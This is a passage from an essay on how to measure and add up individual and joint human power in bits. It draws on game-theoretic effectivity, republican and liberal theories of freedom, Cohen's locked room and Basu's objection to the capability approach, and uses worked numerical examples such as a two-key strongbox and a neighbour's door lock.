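A seemingly simpler option is to assume that other people do what they are actually doing. This is natural for questions about the present, such as whether Anna could get the money out of the box this afternoon. If Ben is already standing there with his key turned, she can.

Adding up individual power in this way can give strange results. If Ben is turning his key and Anna isn't, Anna has 1 bit of power, because the box will open if she turns hers too. Ben has zero, because nothing he does will open it. The sum matches their joint power of 1 bit, but Anna has all of it even though she is the one not turning her key. If she then turns it, her power stays the same, but Ben's rises to 1 bit and the sum rises to 2.

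It is also ambiguous whether to hold fixed what other people do or how they would react. A prison guard might read the newspaper all day because no prisoner tries to leave. The prisoners can walk out if we hold his actions fixed, but not if we hold fixed how he would react to an escape. Kramer (2003), in *On the Counterfactual Dimension of Negative Liberty*, argues that a person's freedom depends on what others are disposed to do as well as on what they do. Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, describe a similar definition of unfreedom, on which other people's conduct or dispositions can prevent an action. The same applies to help. If Ben would turn his key as soon as Anna reached for hers, she can open the box even though his key is not moving now.

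So it is usually better to fix how people would respond than what they are doing. But dispositions are harder to observe than actions, and they depend on what people want. Philosophers who defend this sort of freedom generally want to keep preferences out of the definition, because otherwise a person could become freer just by no longer wanting what they can't have, a problem that goes back to Isaiah Berlin. Dowding and van Hees (2007) argue in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom* that leaving preferences out also has counterintuitive results.

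Berlin's problem concerns the preferences of the person whose freedom we are measuring. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids that form of the problem because it counts Anna's power over every goal on the list, whether or not she has that goal. But Ben's preferences still affect her power. If he stops wanting the box open, Anna can no longer open it, and any realistic measure should reflect that loss.

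C closely resembles the "freedom function" that Braham (2004) discusses in *Freedom, Power, and Success*. That function, which comes from earlier work by Dowding and van Hees, is a number between 0 and 1 for how far a person can expect to be in a position to exercise a given freedom. In *Counterfactual Success Again* (2008), a reply to Carter and Kramer, Dowding and van Hees say they ultimately want to compare groups of people and whole societies. Such a comparison would need the same assumptions about other people that the strongbox does.

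### Assuming the worst

Under the hostile assumption, others do whatever would most effectively stop the person. Anna then has no power over the strongbox, because Ben would refuse whenever she wanted it open and she couldn't get around his refusal.

The formula for I works poorly under this assumption. Suppose an opponent watches Anna set her staircase switch and then sets the other one. He can defeat her whether she wants light or darkness, so both her chances are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Game theorists have a better tool, effectivity, which describes the results that a person or group can guarantee. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) distinguishes two kinds. A group is α-effective for a result if it has a single strategy that secures the result whatever the others do. It is β-effective if, for anything the others might do, it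 has some strategy that secures the result. That strategy may differ from case to case, so the group may need to know what the others are doing.

For sets of outcomes, *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives the α version as a formula. A group G can force the outcome into a set X when

∃ s_G ∀ s_others : o(s_G, s_others) ∈ X

where s stands for strategies and o for the outcome they produce. For the β version, one puts the "for all" before the "there exists".

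This difference explains much of the staircase lamp result. Anna is β-effective for both light and darkness, because she can get either once she knows how Ben's switch is set, but she is α-effective for neither. Reversing the order of the two phrases, from α to β, therefore raises her power from zero to 1 bit. The order makes no difference with the strongbox, because Anna has no effective response to a refusal.

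Aumann's definitions use expected payoffs and let players randomise, which makes the two kinds of effectivity coincide whenever there are only two players. Anna can get light half the time by tossing a coin, and Ben can stop her from getting it more often by tossing one too. With three players, the two kinds can differ. Aumann gives an example in which two players can protect themselves against the third only if they can adapt to what the third is doing. He also found that the β version is the one that matches the stable outcomes of a game played repeatedly. That makes sense for neighbours, colleagues or governments, who have time to see what the others are doing.

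Under the α version, if Anna can guarantee one thing and Ben can guarantee another, together they can guarantee both. Pauly (2001) calls this property superadditivity in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*. Suppose Anna can paint the wall any of four colours and Ben can paint the door any of three, and neither can stop the other. Together they can produce at least twelve different results. Anna's 2 bits and Ben's 1.58 bits add up to 3.58 bits, which is log₂ 12. The same reasoning applies to any results that people can guarantee on their own, so guaranteed powers never add up to more than joint power. This makes the α version attractive for totals, because adding guaranteed powers can't double count.

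However, the sum leaves out most of what people do together. Neither Anna nor Ben can guarantee that the strongbox opens, so their guaranteed powers add up to zero. Pauly proves that this kind of shortfall is almost unavoidable, because if single individuals can force everything that the whole group can force, then one of them is a dictator who can decide everything alone. Assuming that everyone else is hostile is also unrealistic for most of life. Almost anyone in a busy street could knock Anna down, so she can't guarantee that she'll reach the other end, yet it would be odd to conclude that she has no power to walk down the street.

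Worst cases still matter when somebody is in a position to cause them. Cote discusses philosophers who think that people are unfree if someone could arbitrarily stop them, even if nobody does. He develops a measure of how robustly an option is available, based on how much the world would have to change before the option disappeared. This would distinguish Anna's walk down the street from her dependence on a partner who might refuse to turn his key on any given morning. It is hard to say how large a change in someone's behaviour is, and Cote has to construct a measure of distance between possible worlds to do it.

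### People who respond strategically

Most people pursue their own aims and take account of what others are likely to do, rather than acting randomly or out of hostility. Game theorists usually model this with a Nash equilibrium, where each player is doing as well as they can given what everyone else is doing.

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), define a player's power as the best reward the player could expect if everyone else's strategies stayed fixed, averaged over the goals the player might have. In constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, their powers add up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium.

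The best reward a player could get is at least as high as the reward the player actually gets, and the actual rewards add up to c, so the powers add up to at least c. The sum is exactly c only if no player could do better by changing strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose Anna gets 1 point if the staircase lamp is on and Ben gets 1 point if it is off, so c is 1. If the lamp is on and, for each player, we assume the other leaves their switch alone, Anna already has her point and Ben could get his by flipping his switch. Each has a power of 1, so the sum is 2. If both set their switches by tossing a coin, which is the equilibrium, neither can expect more than half a point whatever they do, so the sum is 1. Stavrianos describes the excess over c as double counting, because when one player makes a mistake, that player could correct it and the others could exploit it.

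This gives Steiner's thesis limited support. When people's aims are completely opposed and everybody plays well, total power in this sense is constant. But the theorem is about expected rewards, which can't simply be replaced by bits, and few real situations are purely competitive.

Stavrianos notes that it also has an awkward consequence, which is that people's total power tends to be lower the better they play. Two beginners at chess can each be one good strategy away from beating the other, while two perfect players can't exploit each other at all. The total correctly describes the opportunities open to each player, but trying to increase it would be perverse, since making everybody worse at chess would raise it.

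Stavrianos suspects that when players all want the same thing, each one's power is as high as it could possibly be. The strongbox shows that this can't be true in every equilibrium. Suppose Anna and Ben both want the box open. If both turn their keys, neither wants to change, so that is an equilibrium. If neither turns a key, neither can gain by turning one alone, so that is an equilibrium too. Each can get the box open in the first equilibrium but not in the second, although they want the same thing in both. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats pure competition and shared aims as two extremes and looks for a general relationship between them, but so far offers only a hypothesis.

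Multiple equilibria are a problem for any measure that assumes a strategic response, because it has to specify which one people will reach. The problem is even harder when people can form groups. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) describes one convention, the γ-core, which assumes that outsiders respond to a group individually rather than forming groups of their own. This is plausible when the outsiders are scattered customers facing a cartel, but much less so when they are members of a trade union. The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's theory assumes no equilibrium, partly to avoid having to choose among several.

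Strategic models are most useful when we know what people want and have a good reason to expect one equilibrium, such as a long-standing custom. When an aggregate has to cover many people whose aims we don't know, averaging over goals seems a better default, with the guaranteed figure reported next to it. A person whose average power is much higher than their guaranteed power depends on other people's goodwill. Totals from before and after a change have to be compared under the same assumption. With both keys turned, switching from the observed assumption to the hostile one would reduce the strongbox's total from 2 bits to zero, even though neither key had moved.

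## Deciding whether control over other people counts

In the strongbox example, Anna and Ben had power over a box, and each affected the other only by helping or refusing to help. But people can also control one another directly. A landlord can decide whether a tenant gets into the building, and a parent can decide whether a child goes out to play. It isn't obvious whether this control should count toward the landlord's or the parent's power when we calculate a total.

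In practice, the list of outcomes determines whether control over other people counts as power. If outcomes are states of the whole world, they include where my neighbour spends the evening, and I have more power if I can decide that. If they are facts about my own situation, controlling my neighbour's evening adds nothing to my power. Anyone who draws up a list of outcomes therefore takes a position on control over other people, even if they don't mean to.

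### A lock on someone else's door

Suppose M and S are neighbours, and each can spend the day at home, in the park, at the library or in town. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, each has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, and the sum is 4 bits. M then gets a remote-controlled lock on S's front door. Whenever M locks it, S has to stay at home.

If M's goals include the state of the door, she can combine any of her four places with a locked or unlocked door. That makes eight goals, and she can attain any of them with certainty, so she has 3 bits. If her goals cover only her own location, she still has 2 bits.

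S's power depends on how often he expects M to use the lock. If she never uses it, he can reach all four places and has 2 bits. If she uses it half the time, he can still be sure of staying at home but has an even chance of reaching each of the other three places, so his power is log₂ (1 + ¼ + ¼ + ¼), or 0.81 bits. If he has to expect the worst, he can count only on staying at home and has 0 bits.

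| What S expects | S | M, if the door counts | Sum | M, if it doesn't | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no lock | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| M never uses the lock | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| M uses it half the time | 0.81 | 3 | 3.81 | 2 | 2.81 |
| The worst | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The total of 5 involves double counting, because M's 3 bits include the power to keep S at home, while S's 2 bits depend on M not using that power. If M instead locks the door about 42% of the time, S loses exactly the 1 bit that M gains, so the changes cancel and the sum stays at 4, the same as without a lock.

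The result is odder if S also gets a lock on M's door. If neither ever uses their lock, each has 3 bits and the total rises from 4 to 6. Yet neither can do anything more with their own day than before, and each now depends on the other's restraint. Giving extra weight to the less powerful person wouldn't help, because they are equally powerful throughout.

The effect is stronger when goals describe the whole world. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state a goal, which avoids drawing up a list. Suppose each goal specifies where both M and S end up, which makes 16 goals. Without the lock, M controls only her own place, and S is equally likely to be in any of his four. M attains each goal with probability ¼, so her power is log₂ (16 × 1/16), or zero. With ζ = 2, unpredictable results reduce her power, so S's freedom of movement counts against her. With the lock,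 she can be certain of attaining any of the four goals that have S at home, while the other 12 stay at ¼, and her power rises to log₂ 4.75, or 2.25 bits.

A quarter of M's goals have S at home, so if M locks the door whenever that suits her goal, she locks it a quarter of the time. S loses 0.57 bits of power, but the total goes up by about 1.7 bits. If we measured each person's power only by their own whereabouts and M locked the door just as often, the total would go down by 0.57 bits. (Heitzig and Potham's version also counts the starting state as a goal, which changes these figures but not their direction.) So whether M's lock raises or lowers total human power can depend entirely on the list of goals.

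Leaving other people off the list makes it hard to predict how M will treat them, because Heitzig and Potham use the same goals to measure her power and to predict what she will do. If none of M's goals concern S, she has no reason in the model either to lock him in or to leave the door alone, so S's chances can only be guessed. The prediction therefore has to include her wishes about other people, even if satisfying them doesn't count towards her power.

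### Power to and power over

Political theorists distinguish power *to* do something from power *over* someone. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) finds both ideas in Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes described power in *Leviathan* (1651) as a person's means of obtaining some future good. More recently, and in the same tradition, Peter Morriss defined it as the capacity to effect outcomes. The best-known modern definition of power over people comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

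Abizadeh thinks power over people is one kind of power to bring things about. If so, M's control of S's door is an ordinary part of her power, and anyone who leaves it out needs a reason. But he denies that all social power is power over someone, since people achieve a great deal with other people's help. He thinks theorists miss this because they confuse power over someone with the ability to overcome that person's resistance. He defines a person's social power as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty.

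Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this definition makes all of an agent's powers social. He drops resistance from the definition and says that people have social power when they can bring something about with the help of partners and thereby affect others, whom he calls patients. This fits the lock example better, because M has power over S even on a day when S would rather stay in and has nothing to resist.

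Others doubt that power over people is distinct from power to do things. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that power to do things also consists in relations between people, so both are aspects of a single social power. Both involve changing someone else's incentives and obtaining an outcome, according to a passage quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*. Someone without a car, for example, might be able to get to town only by persuading a neighbour to drive. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, replies that our dependence on one another is an important fact about society but doesn't change the concept of power as an ability. He would also define power over people more narrowly. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judges the exchange inconclusive and proposes a position in between.

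Morriss's reply seems sufficient for measurement. We can calculate a person's chance of getting to town whether they drive, take the bus or ask the neighbour. But Pansardi's argument does rule out one way of leaving out power over people, which is to exclude everything a person does *by means of* others. That would exclude most of what anyone can do. If we want to leave something out, it has to be certain outcomes, such as where the neighbour ends up, rather than certain ways of achieving outcomes.

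### Power as a fixed quantity

Abizadeh also quotes Hobbes's *Elements of Law* (1640), which defines power very differently, as only the excess of one person's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. If M has 3 bits and S has 2, M's excess is 1 and S's is −1. These add up to zero, as they would for any two people, however much each could do. Steiner's argument for a constant total relies on premises about space or material objects, but here the subtraction alone guarantees the total, so the total can't show whether people have become more powerful.

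The sociologist Talcott Parsons was the best-known opponent of zero-sum views of power, which hold that one person's gain is always another's loss. In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), he compared the role of power in politics to that of money in an economy, which suggests that the amount of power can grow, as the amount of money can. According to the reference entry *collective and distributive power*, he had distinguished two kinds of power in a 1960 essay. Distributive power is A's power over B, and it is zero-sum if there is a fixed amount to share out. Collective power is the power of A and B together, which they can increase by cooperating.

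Parsons was right that people can gain power together, but this doesn't show that everyone gains. The entry describes collective power as power over a third party, who may well lose by it. If three landlords agree to refuse the same tenant, they gain joint power at the tenant's expense. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) argues that Parsons's account was at least as partisan as the one he wanted to replace, because he treated most of the main points in dispute as unimportant.

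*Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, argues that everyone's power could increase at once, at least in principle, if power primarily means being able to carry out one's own intentions rather than controlling others. The table partly supports this. When the door doesn't count, the total can never exceed 4, but anything that opened up a fifth place to both neighbours would increase the power of each. Counting control over people doesn't make power zero-sum either, because M gains 1 bit from the lock while S loses between 0 and 2 bits.

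### A lock that nobody uses

Republicans, whose name refers to a tradition that goes back to the Roman republic, think S has lost freedom even if M never uses her lock and he can spend every day as he likes. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans considered a slave wholly unfree however much latitude the master allowed, because the slave needed the master's permission. His modern example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she wants at election time. Pettit thinks the employee has latitude but lacks liberty, since what she may say is ultimately up to the employer.

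The republican view comes closest to the table's row where S expects the worst, but it doesn't assume that everyone is hostile. Pettit objects to a power to interfere *at will*, and the law, social norms and the prospect of other people's contempt can all check such a power. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without having good reason for fear or deference. If M would go to prison for locking S in, S might pass this test and keep his 2 bits, even though she could still physically do it. The same goes for Anna and the strangers in a busy street who could knock her down.

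According to Pettit, if M doesn't know that her lock works, she has the material means of interfering but not the power to interfere. S doesn't need to know about the lock to be less free, and may learn of it only years later.

Schmidt rejects the republican view in favour of a liberal one. Other liberals, including Carter and Kramer, hold that an unused power matters only to the extent that it makes interference more likely. If there is a 1% chance that M will lock the door on any given day, S has 1.98 bits, so her lock barely reduces his power.

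Republicans can answer that the 1% might have two different explanations. A court might punish M if she locked the door, or she might just be in a good mood. In the second case, S has a reason to keep her in a good mood. Suppose he can also choose each day whether to criticise M or flatter her. Without the lock, he has eight combinations of place and behaviour, or 3 bits. If M would lock him in whenever he criticised her, he could combine flattery with all four places but criticism only with staying at home. That leaves five combinations, or 2.32 bits. Even if he flatters her every day and she never locks the door, he has still lost 0.68 bits.

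A liberal measure can therefore register an unused lock if it counts combinations and accounts for how M would respond. But it won't register everything republicans object to. If M would leave the door open whatever S did, S keeps all his combinations, and the only remaining objection is that the decision is hers. Only the gap between S's expected power and his guaranteed power reflects that objection.

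Niko Kolodny, as Pettit describes him, is mainly concerned with subordination, which means standing below someone else in a social hierarchy. A person can be subordinate because others have more power or status, even if none of them can interfere with that person's choices. The difference has to affect how the people involved act or feel, so M could end S's subordination by refusing to use or endorse her power. On Pettit's view, M can't end domination that way, because S would still depend on her refusal. We can't tell from the sum of their power whether S is subordinate in Kolodny's sense, because 3 bits for M and 2 for S give the same total as 2.5 bits each.

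### Four ways of counting

One could treat M's control of the door in at least four ways. The figures below are for the case where she locks it half the time.

| What counts towards M's power | M | S | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All control | 3 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| Only her own situation | 2 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| Her own situation minus her control over others | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Her own situation plus authorised control over others | 3 or 2 | 0.81 | 3.81 or 2.81 |

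Counting all control is the simplest policy, and it fits the view that power over people is a kind of power to act. But it counts the two neighbours as more powerful when each gets a lock on the other's door. The result also depends on how finely goals are described. If M's lock had seven settings that all kept the door shut, she would have eight door goals instead of two, and 5 bits instead of 3. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals may come in many more variations than others. Pettit's sensible rule for options is to treat two versions as different only if the difference matters to the person or by convention, but someone has to judge whether it does.

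If we count only people's power over their own situation, M gets no credit for the lock, while S's loss still reduces the total. But it is hard to say where one person's situation ends. Having dinner together is part of both M's and S's situations, and neither can bring it about alone. If M is afraid of S, she has an interest in whether he is at home. Pettit's list of basic liberties might provide a boundary. It includes managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house, having access to material resources and entering into contracts. He says such lists vary between societies and periods, so a total based on one would be hard to compare across centuries.

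In the table, subtracting control over others counts the same harm twice, because S's 0.81 bits already reflect M's use of the lock. Subtraction is attractive if we regard such control as a threat, and it makes more sense if M never uses the lock, in which case S's figure stays at 2. Even then, lowering S's figure would be clearer, because he is the one who is worse off.

The last policy is to count M's control only when she has authority for it, as she might if S gave her the lock because he sleepwalks. This policy has the drawback that Carter found in moralised definitions of freedom, which is that we have to know whether an arrangement is legitimate before we can measure it. Pettit's distinction between arbitrary power and arbitrary interference partly avoids this problem. He calls power arbitrary when nothing checks it, which is a matter of fact. We could count M's control if somebody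 can stop her from misusing it, without deciding whether she ought to have it. But a check can be in place without being effective, and deciding how effective it must be would take some judgement.

### Parents, officials, employers and money

A parent who keeps a two-year-old off the road has power over the child, and few people would object. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* adopts the philosopher Amy Allen's classification, in which power over people is not always bad and domination is the kind that unjustly harms them. Subtracting such control handles this case badly, because parents' power would fall with every child they looked after. Counting all control would credit a parent equally for restraining a toddler and a seventeen-year-old. If we count only people's own situations, the child loses some options today but, if the restraint prevents an accident, gains far more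 over the following decades. This seems the right description, but it requires a measure that covers a long enough period.

Authorised control is harder to measure for officials. When Barack Obama became president, the governor of Illinois, Rod Blagojevich, had to appoint someone to Obama's former Senate seat. Dorsey (2025), in *Abuse of Power*, recounts that according to investigators Blagojevich tried to sell the seat to the highest bidder, and that the state legislature impeached him. Suppose there were four candidates. The law authorised him to choose any of them, so he had 2 bits of control whether he chose on merit or for money. A measure of authorised control would therefore need to account for what an official is allowed to get in return for a decision, as well as whether the official is allowed to make it.

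If we count only people's power over their own situations, we leave out the governor's choice of senator and most other public decisions. A voter who helps set a tax is deciding what other people pay, so very little of the voter's power would count. It would be strange to leave all this out of a total of human power. It would be better to treat public decisions as outcomes in their own right and measure people's power over them separately.

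Employers combine both difficulties. A manager who sends each of ten workers to one of two shops every morning has 10 bits of control over where they spend the day. The workers agreed to this when they took the job, so one might call it authorised. But the manager may also be legally entitled to fire them for their politics, so legal permission doesn't rule out the unchecked power that Pettit objects to. The P2P Foundation's *Power-To vs Power-Over* summarises a further doubt from the Marxist theorist John Holloway. Workers can refuse to work for a given employer without immediate punishment, but if they have no other way to make a living, refusing cuts them off from what they need to survive. Counting only people's own situations at least reflects this in the workers' figures, because a worker who can't afford to quit can reach fewer outcomes than one who can.

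The question arises in its most general form with money. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that a person's power in bits might rise in proportion to their money, if they can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. For example, a woman might pay ten people to paint one fence each, red or green as she asks. She can produce 2¹⁰ patterns, so she has 10 bits, and with twice the money and twice the fences she would have 20. But each painter could use the wrong colour and forgo the pay. If we count this as the painter's power, the ten painters also have 10 bits between them, and the total is 20 bits, though the ten fences allow only 10.

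It helps to ask whose situation the money changes. The colours of the fences are part of the woman's own situation, so they should count towards her power, even though she gets them through other people. Paying the same ten people to stay at home on election day would affect them and the election, but not her own situation. Excluding everything people pay others to do would make a rich person count as hardly more powerful than a poor one, since even buying bread means paying someone to bake it. For most purposes, then, it works best to count people's power over their own situations and measure power over public decisions separately, though cases like the shared dinner still require judgement.

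Heitzig and Potham leave people's influence on one another's power to future research, which they say would require both game theory and empirical work on how people behave. They expect their system to be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, but they haven't analysed this formally, and they attribute it to the system's aversion to inequality rather than to any special treatment of power over people. The empirical work matters in the lock example because, if M's control of the door counts, her lock raises the total when she uses it on fewer than 42% of days and lowers it when she uses it more often.

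## Finding options that cannot all be used at once

M closed off S's options with a lock, but people can also close off one another's options just by using their own. If Anna takes the last seat on a bus, nobody else can have it. If we add up the passengers' individual powers, we count that seat once for every person who could have taken it.

### The locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known example in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983). Ten people are in a room with a heavy locked door and a single key. Whoever takes the key to the door can leave, but sensors let only one person through, and after that nobody inside can open the door. In Cohen's example, nobody tries to leave, so each of the ten is free to go. But they can't all go, and Cohen says they are collectively unfree.

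Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares this room with one that people can leave one after another without locking anyone in. The second room seems to offer more freedom. But most theorists treat a group's freedom as some aggregate of its members' freedom, and each person is free to leave either room. The two rooms therefore seem to get the same score, so either the aggregate leaves something out or we have misdescribed how free each prisoner is.

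Cohen used the room to make a point about workers. Defenders of capitalism sometimes say that workers are free because any of them can work their way out of the working class. Suppose a town has 100 workers and 10 openings for people who want to start a business, and only 5 workers are trying for one. Any one of the other 95 could get an opening if they tried. Cohen accepts that each worker is free to leave the working class in this sense. But he calls the workers "an imprisoned class" because at most 10 of the 100 can leave.

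George Brenkert challenged the inference from spare openings to individual freedom, and Cohen defended it in a reply, *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985). The inference does need the extra assumption that individuals are able to take the openings. A worker with no savings can't buy a shop just because one is for sale.

Other critics doubt that collective unfreedom is a problem, even if Cohen is right about individuals. John Gray pointed out that the subscribers to a telephone system can't all use it at once, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree. Frank Hindriks argues that only groups that can make decisions, such as companies, can be free or unfree, and ten strangers in a room are not such a group. Hindriks's point is mainly about the word "free". Even if the ten strangers can't make decisions as a group, we can still ask which results they could produce if they could,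 which is what joint power measures.

### Counting the combinations

We can find these conflicts by listing what each person can do, listing which combinations can occur, and comparing the two. In Cohen's room, each of the ten people can leave or stay, which is 1 bit each, so their individual powers add up to 10 bits. If these choices didn't conflict, there would be 1,024 combinations, as there were for the ten lamps. Only 11 can occur, because either nobody leaves or exactly one person does, so joint power is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. In Schmidt's second room, all 1,024 combinations can occur, so joint power is the full 10 bits.

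Checking people in pairs can miss limits that only affect larger groups. If the door let out five people before locking, any two could leave together, but six could not. Large groups have too many combinations to list, but we can often count them. In the town, at most 10 of 100 workers can move up, which leaves about 19 trillion combinations, or 44.1 bits. Adding up the workers' separate choices would give 100 bits.

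The sum of 10 bits for Cohen's room assumes that the others stay put while we measure each person's power. Suppose instead that each of the others tries to leave with probability one half, as they would if we averaged over the goals "leave" and "stay", and that chance decides who gets the key. If Anna also tries with probability one half, somebody gets out unless all ten stay, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Each person therefore leaves just under 10% of the time. Since each tries only half the time, an attempt succeeds about 20% of the time.

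Anna can still stay whenever she wants to. With ζ = 2 and no discounting for delay, her power is

I = log₂ (1² + 0.20²) = 0.06 bits

and the sum for all ten people is about 0.56 bits. So the sum was far above the joint power of 3.46 bits when we assumed that nobody else would try, and is now far below it. The higher figure counts the same exit ten times. The lower one ignores the fact that the ten could agree on who should leave.

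### Are the prisoners in one another's power?

Schmidt's own solution keeps the aggregate but describes the prisoners differently. He applies the republican view of unused power to Cohen's room, where any prisoner can take away most of what the others can do by walking through the door. Nobody has this power in the second room, so each person there is freer and the aggregate is higher.

A prisoner who is afraid of being locked in can leave first. Schmidt agrees that this gives the prisoners some control, but he thinks it isn't enough. If a friend has the power to drop in on me, I can refuse to open the door, ask her to go, or rely on the police if she breaks in while I'm away. A prisoner can only act beforehand, and only by locking up nine people forever. Schmidt compares this to a woman who could stop a man from humiliating her in public only by shooting him. It would be absurd to say that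 she consents to the humiliation because she doesn't shoot.

The guaranteed figures used for the strongbox also differ between the two rooms. In Cohen's room, a prisoner who assumes the worst can count only on staying, so each prisoner has 0 bits. In the second room, each prisoner can guarantee either leaving or staying, and so has 1 bit. The totals are 0 and 10 bits.

Kramer reaches the same ranking without the republican view. Someone who moves from the second room to Cohen's loses the option of leaving without trapping anyone, but gains the option of leaving and trapping nine people. Kramer gives more weight to the harmless option, so on his account the move reduces the person's freedom. Schmidt answers with a variation in which nine of the prisoners are criminals who, if locked in, would serve exactly the sentences they deserve. The tenth is innocent, would be locked in for life, and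 has to wait two hours before she may leave. She would wrong nobody by leaving, so Kramer's weights don't reduce her freedom, even though everything she can do depends on the other nine for those two hours.

This is a good objection to Kramer, but it doesn't settle whether the republican view is right. Schmidt rejected that view in his 2013 thesis, and the later article presents the locked room as one argument for it, not a decisive one.

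Schmidt acknowledges that the republican explanation also doesn't extend to Cohen's workers. A worker who opens a shop doesn't lock the others in, and employers have more power over workers than workers have over one another. Schmidt argues instead that each worker is less free than each owner. Moving up can take years of hard work, saving and debt, and it may fail. It also depends on university admissions officers, scholarship foundations and employers, whose choices nobody adequately checks. For instance, a university might prefer applicants whose parents went there.

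Schmidt's reasons may apply to real workers, but they don't cover Cohen's point. Suppose each worker in the town could take an opening tomorrow with no effort, debt or dependence on an admissions officer, but there were still only 10 openings. Schmidt's reasons would no longer apply, but 90 of the 100 workers would still have to stay, and the joint power of all 100 would still be 44.1 bits.

### Why options conflict

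Cohen's door is a *rival* resource: one person's use of it prevents someone else's. Chairs and telephone lines are rival too, but they become free again. If 100 subscribers share 10 lines, at most 10 can talk at any moment, so their joint power at that moment is 44.1 bits, the same as the workers'. Over a whole day, however, every combination of callers is possible. Waiting may also help the workers, if new openings appear while they are still young enough to use them, but it doesn't help Cohen's prisoners, because the door opens only once. Any list of possible combinations therefore has to include the period it covers. The effect of time is a large part of the difference between Gray's telephones and Cohen's room.

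Some resources are not rival. *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) mentions a model in which people who can't read get part of the benefit of literacy from living with someone who can. Several people in a household can benefit from the same reader, so counting the benefit once for each of them isn't necessarily double counting.

Some positions are scarce by definition. Only one person can come first in a race, and only a tenth of the population can be in the richest tenth. A second door would help Cohen's prisoners, but nothing could let two people each finish ahead of everyone else. Whether more openings would free the workers depends partly on whether their situation is more like the prisoners' or the racers'. Not everybody can live by employing others, because somebody has to be employed, but everybody could in principle be self-employed or own a share of a cooperative.

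In other cases, everyone can take the same action at once, but it gets them what they want only if most other people don't take it. Ten neighbours might each want the beach to themselves. If we list who goes to the beach and who stays at home, all 1,024 combinations are possible and there seems to be no conflict. If we list who has the beach to themselves, there are only 11 possibilities, as in the locked room. We can therefore overlook a conflict if we list people's actions rather than the results.

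Even without a physical shortage, trade can make one person's options depend on another's. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by Anthony Atkinson in which a monopolist sells bicycles that help people earn more. Suppose a bicycle costs £4 a week to supply and would add between £5 and £10 a week to a villager's earnings, with the villagers spread evenly over that range. The monopolist makes the most money by charging £7 a week. This excludes 40% of the villagers, although the bicycle is worth more to each of them than it costs to supply.

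If the range widens because the richest villagers can now earn an extra £15 with a bicycle, the monopolist's best price rises to £9.50. Someone who would gain £8 from a bicycle could afford one before and now can't, although nothing about that person has changed. It is still physically possible for everyone to have one, so whether "everyone has a bicycle" belongs on the list of combinations depends on whether we take the monopolist's pricing as given.

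### Basu's objection

Economists encountered the same problem in the capability approach, which Amartya Sen developed from about 1980 to judge how well people's lives are going. Sen uses "functionings" to mean the things a person manages to do or be, such as getting to work quickly or being well nourished, and "capability" to mean the set of functionings a person could achieve. Two people who each own a bicycle might have different capabilities because one has a disability. A capability set is therefore close to what individual power measures, and it usually describes one person at a time.

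In a 1987 review of Sen's work, Kaushik Basu objected that one person's options depend on what others choose, so people's capability sets may not be attainable together. Basu and López-Calva illustrate this with a market where two people trade two goods. Suppose Anna has ten loaves, Ben has ten bottles of wine, and a loaf trades for a bottle. If each spends their whole budget, each can apparently have any mixture of ten items, from ten loaves to ten bottles. That gives each person 11 possible mixtures, or 3.46 bits, for a sum of 6.92 bits.

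But if Anna takes seven loaves and three bottles, Ben is left with three loaves and seven bottles. Only 11 of the 121 pairs of mixtures are possible, so their joint power is 3.46 bits, half the sum of their individual powers.

The problem is less visible in a large market. Schokkaert notes in *The capabilities approach* that we can assume one person's choices there don't affect prices. Any one shopper can then buy any combination of goods they can afford. But shoppers still couldn't all buy the same expensive item if there weren't enough of it, so each shopper's freedom depends on the others' choices, much as in Cohen's room.

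Basu and López-Calva add that it is easy to make a capability set larger without changing anything important. If Ben already has the mixture he likes best, offering him many others that he likes less would make his capability set much larger, but he would choose as before. This may be too hasty an objection to measuring power, since the measure is meant to count options that people don't use. But if the new mixtures include loaves that Anna is also counting on, they increase Ben's individual figure by more than they add to what the two can have together.

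Basu and López-Calva think that preferences can matter as well as physical availability. At a party with a hundred guests and ten chairs, one chair stays empty all evening because most people would rather stand and talk. In a train compartment with a hundred passengers and ten seats, one seat stays empty because everyone is too polite to take it. Basu and López-Calva say that each guest is free to sit down, but that it would be wrong to say the same of each passenger.

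Counting combinations gives 44.1 bits for both places, because at most 10 of 100 people can sit in each, so it can't explain the difference. The chance of success can explain it if we base that chance on what people want. Suppose each guest wants a chair 5% of the time, every passenger always wants a seat, and who gets one is random when too many people want to sit. A guest who wants to sit then succeeds more than 99% of the time and has 0.99 bits of power, whereas a passenger succeeds 10% of the time and has 0.01 bits.

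However, if we base the chance on what people would actually do, a passenger who ignored good manners could take the empty seat. One could therefore say that each passenger is free to sit and that politeness stops them. Basu and López-Calva's verdict on the train seems right only if we ask what would happen if everyone acted on their wishes.

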